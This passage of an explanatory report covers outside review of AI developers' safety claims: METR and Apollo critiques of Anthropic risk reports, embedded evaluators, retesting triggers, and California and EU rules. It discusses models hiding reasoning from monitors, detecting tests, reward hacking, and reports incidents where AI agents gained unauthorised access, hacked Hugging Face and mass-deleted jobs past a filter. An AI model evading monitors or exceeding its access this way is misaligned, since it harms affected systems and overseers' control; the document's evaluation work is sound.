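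METR's main disagreement with Anthropic that year was about how far a monitor could rely on Opus 4's written reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that simple reasoning, such as working out that it is being tested, might never appear in what the model writes, so a monitor that reads the reasoning could be less reliable than Anthropic believed. METR still thought serious sabotage unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

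By March 2026 the models were more capable, and METR wanted better evidence of what they couldn't do. Anthropic's main evidence was a small survey of its own employees, which METR didn't expect to catch dangerous new abilities reliably. METR also criticised the weak elicitation behind some of the results. It still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but said its confidence came partly from the weeks Opus 4.6 had already been in public use without a major incident.

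That reassurance was weaker than it seemed at the time. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January. This happened in a test without the usual cyber safeguards, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use. But it shows that a serious incident can go unnoticed for seven months, which makes a few weeks without a known incident rather poor evidence of safety.

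METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, received on 11 February and 3 March. It recommends that readers use its review of the February version, because that review assesses the report as METR first received it. This is good advice for any outside review, because once a company has corrected its report in response to a reviewer's comments, a second review partly measures how well the company responded to those comments.

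In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that the company had withheld from the public version.

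Safety that comes from limited capability may not last beyond the current models, and Anthropic's argument also relies on limited capability. The first claim in the August Risk Report is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities could change suddenly with scale. The invented company should record the same kind of dependence next to its decision. If it deploys the agent partly because the agent usually fails to produce a working flaw, somebody has to check after every upgrade that this is still true.

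### Evaluators who work inside a developer

An outsider can check the reasoning in a company's report but not whether the report describes what happens inside the company. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), Rein and Kaufman found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified the fixes. Much of the reviewers' work was estimating the share of agents' activity that OpenAI monitored, which nobody could have calculated from the company's publications.

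Apollo Research's proposal for embedded evaluators would make this kind of access routine. The evaluators could ask for the logs behind a figure instead of accepting it. Apollo Research also wants third parties to examine training, including early versions of the model, the reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. It argues that tests of the finished model won't be enough to assess scheming.

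Anthropic has adopted part of this idea. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six-person team has company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review of the Risk Report, though it made no redactions. Under the new terms it has no veto, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can still require some redactions.

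Redactions can matter as much as a veto. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that the redactions had affected important evidence. In March, by contrast, the redacted passages had made little difference to METR's conclusions. The more access evaluators have, the more of their evidence is likely to be secret, so the public has to take more of it on trust.

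That makes the evaluators' independence more important. Anthropic says they shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. METR assessed Mythos 5.1 before release under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). Unpaid evaluators don't risk losing a fee, but they can still lose their access, which would leave them with little to publish.

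In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss those supervisors.

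Gyges is right that METR can publish a criticism but can't stop a deployment. Still, METR's record is better than the charge of closeness suggests. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. An evaluator that can't stop a deployment can still tell the public that a company's argument is bad, provided the company doesn't redact the reasons.

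Apollo has a different conflict of interest, because its findings could increase demand for what it sells or plans to sell. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes both Watcher, a monitoring tool that Apollo is building, and a red-team exercise against one of Anthropic's monitors. A poor result for a developer's monitor could help Apollo find customers, but it might also lose it the next contract. Apollo also intends to provide the training assessments that it says should become standard. A government institute such as AISI has nothing to sell, but Apollo Research notes that developers still grant access to their systems voluntarily, so AISI also has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

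The August Risk Report includes a review by Claude, which might catch mistakes but hardly counts as independent. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests are probably the best protection against these conflicts of interest, because a second evaluator with different interests can rerun them.

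### Real events as tests

After an agent is deployed, real incidents test the safeguards in ways the red team may not have thought of. An investigator can trace each incident through the monitoring to find the step that failed.

Mythos Preview accidentally mass-deleted computing jobs on two occasions. An evaluation of the monitor alone would count both incidents as detected, but the later filtering stage surfaced neither, so the system as a whole missed both.

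The company can learn something even from two incidents. In Anthropic's earlier test, its filter forwarded four of five planted transcripts. If it also had an 80% chance of forwarding each accident, and the two chances were independent, it would have missed both only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The most likely explanation is that the planted attacks resembled what the filter was designed to detect and the accidents didn't. The 4% figure is rough, since the two deletions were probably alike and may not have gone through the same filter as the planted attacks. Still, a developer could respond by planting accidents as well as attacks in the next test.

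People can fail at the last step too. Anthropic's automated monitors flag faulty training environments, such as those where a model can earn a reward by cheating. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false positives, so the faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing a flag. The invented company could check its engineers' decisions by giving a sample of dismissed flags to a second engineer, who doesn't know what the first one decided.

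Incidents are also evidence of whether the company can find its own failures. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, and the company found it while assembling transcripts for METR. This benefit of outside review depends little on the reviewer's skill, because someone at the company has to gather the records and may notice that some are missing.

After a more serious incident, outsiders may also need to check the developer's account. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee then worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to form an independent view of how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text.

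Developers can use incidents at other companies to design tests. Anthropic based some simulated scenarios on details OpenAI published about the Hugging Face hack. Anthropic had deliberately trained one model on 80 environments it knew were vulnerable to cheating, and that model attacked outside systems in the simulations. Its production models didn't misbehave to the same degree. Apollo Research recommends linking evaluation results to incident databases, which would let others compare tests with real incidents. The records would need to include how each safeguard performed, since readers can't tell from a list of harms alone which test overestimated a safeguard's effectiveness.

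### When to test again

The company should also decide in advance which changes to the agent, its safeguards or its work require a new test, and how much of the evaluation to repeat.

| What has changed | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| The company adopts a new model, or trains the old one further | The agent may complete more attacks or reveal less in its reasoning | Everything, with the new model as attacker |
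| The agent gets new tools or permissions | It can cause harms that the claim doesn't cover | New side tasks that use the new access |
| The company changes the monitor, its instructions, the threshold or the filter | The detection and false positive rates belong to the old version | The saved attacks and honest runs, plus some new attacks |
| Somebody discloses a weakness | The red team may have missed it, and a later model may learn of it | Attacks based on the weakness, before and after the repair |
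| A real incident occurs | The test may have left out that kind of failure | A safe reconstruction of the incident, with variations |

A new model is the clearest case for repeating the tests. The AI Security Institute found that models are becoming harder to monitor, so a monitor can become less effective even if it hasn't changed.

Training can have this effect unintentionally. Before Anthropic overhauled its training system in April, it found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. The company tries hard to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. A customer might see only a routine update, but a monitor that relies on reading the reasoning would need to be tested again.

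New permissions are easier to overlook because an administrator can grant one in a minute. If the invented company let its agent release code without an engineer's approval, the model and the monitor would stay the same, but flagged code might reach customers before anyone read it. The company could add the control evaluation to its form for requesting new access.

A developer may need to repeat its tests because of changes outside the company. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report listed conditions under which its conclusions would also apply to later models. METR thought the list should include another condition, that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale with possibly weaker safeguards. If another developer started doing so, the risk could rise even if nothing changed at Anthropic.

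A fixed schedule helps catch gradual changes that nobody thought worth reporting. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy calls for a new Risk Report every three to six months. That is too slow to be the only trigger for retesting, since a company can change a filter many times in three months. The invented company could automatically rerun its saved attacks after every change to the monitor, which would take little effort, and bring the red team back twice a year to develop new attacks.

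Tests also become less informative over time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had become saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to separate them. Similarly, once the monitor catches every attack in a saved set, those attacks can still show whether a monitor has got worse, but a perfect score is no longer much evidence of how it would handle a new attack.

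### What the law requires

California and the European Union have rules relevant to safeguard testing. These rules apply to developers of the most powerful models, so they don't require a company that only uses an agent, like the invented company, to run a control evaluation.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well its safeguards work, and how it reviews those safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The act doesn't prescribe a test or set a pass mark.

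The act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Control evaluations test for similar behaviour, but the act excludes evaluations designed to bring it out. An attack that a red team orders is therefore exempt, while the same attack by an agent doing its normal work could be reportable.

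The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers who sign it a way to show that they comply with the act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories agree to define in advance what level of risk they will accept, with a safety margin, and to proceed only if the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model, or adding safeguards and reassessing the risk.

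Signatories must also test their safeguards under adversarial pressure, and the more their case relies on a safeguard, the more deeply they must test it. The code's examples are jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, which suggest misuse by people, but it also lists loss of control among the risks that signatories must assess. A developer that considers this risk acceptable because of its monitors would have trouble meeting the code without something like a control evaluation. The code also generally requires independent outside evaluators, except when a model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Signatories must update their assessments when new tools, a serious incident or another change materially undermines them.

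California's law holds a developer to its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise little in it. Calvin accuses Anthropic of doing this by writing a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends both that framework and the changes to the safety policy on grounds of flexibility. A regulator could reduce the incentive by requiring every framework to state a measurable claim about its safeguards and the result that would refute that claim.
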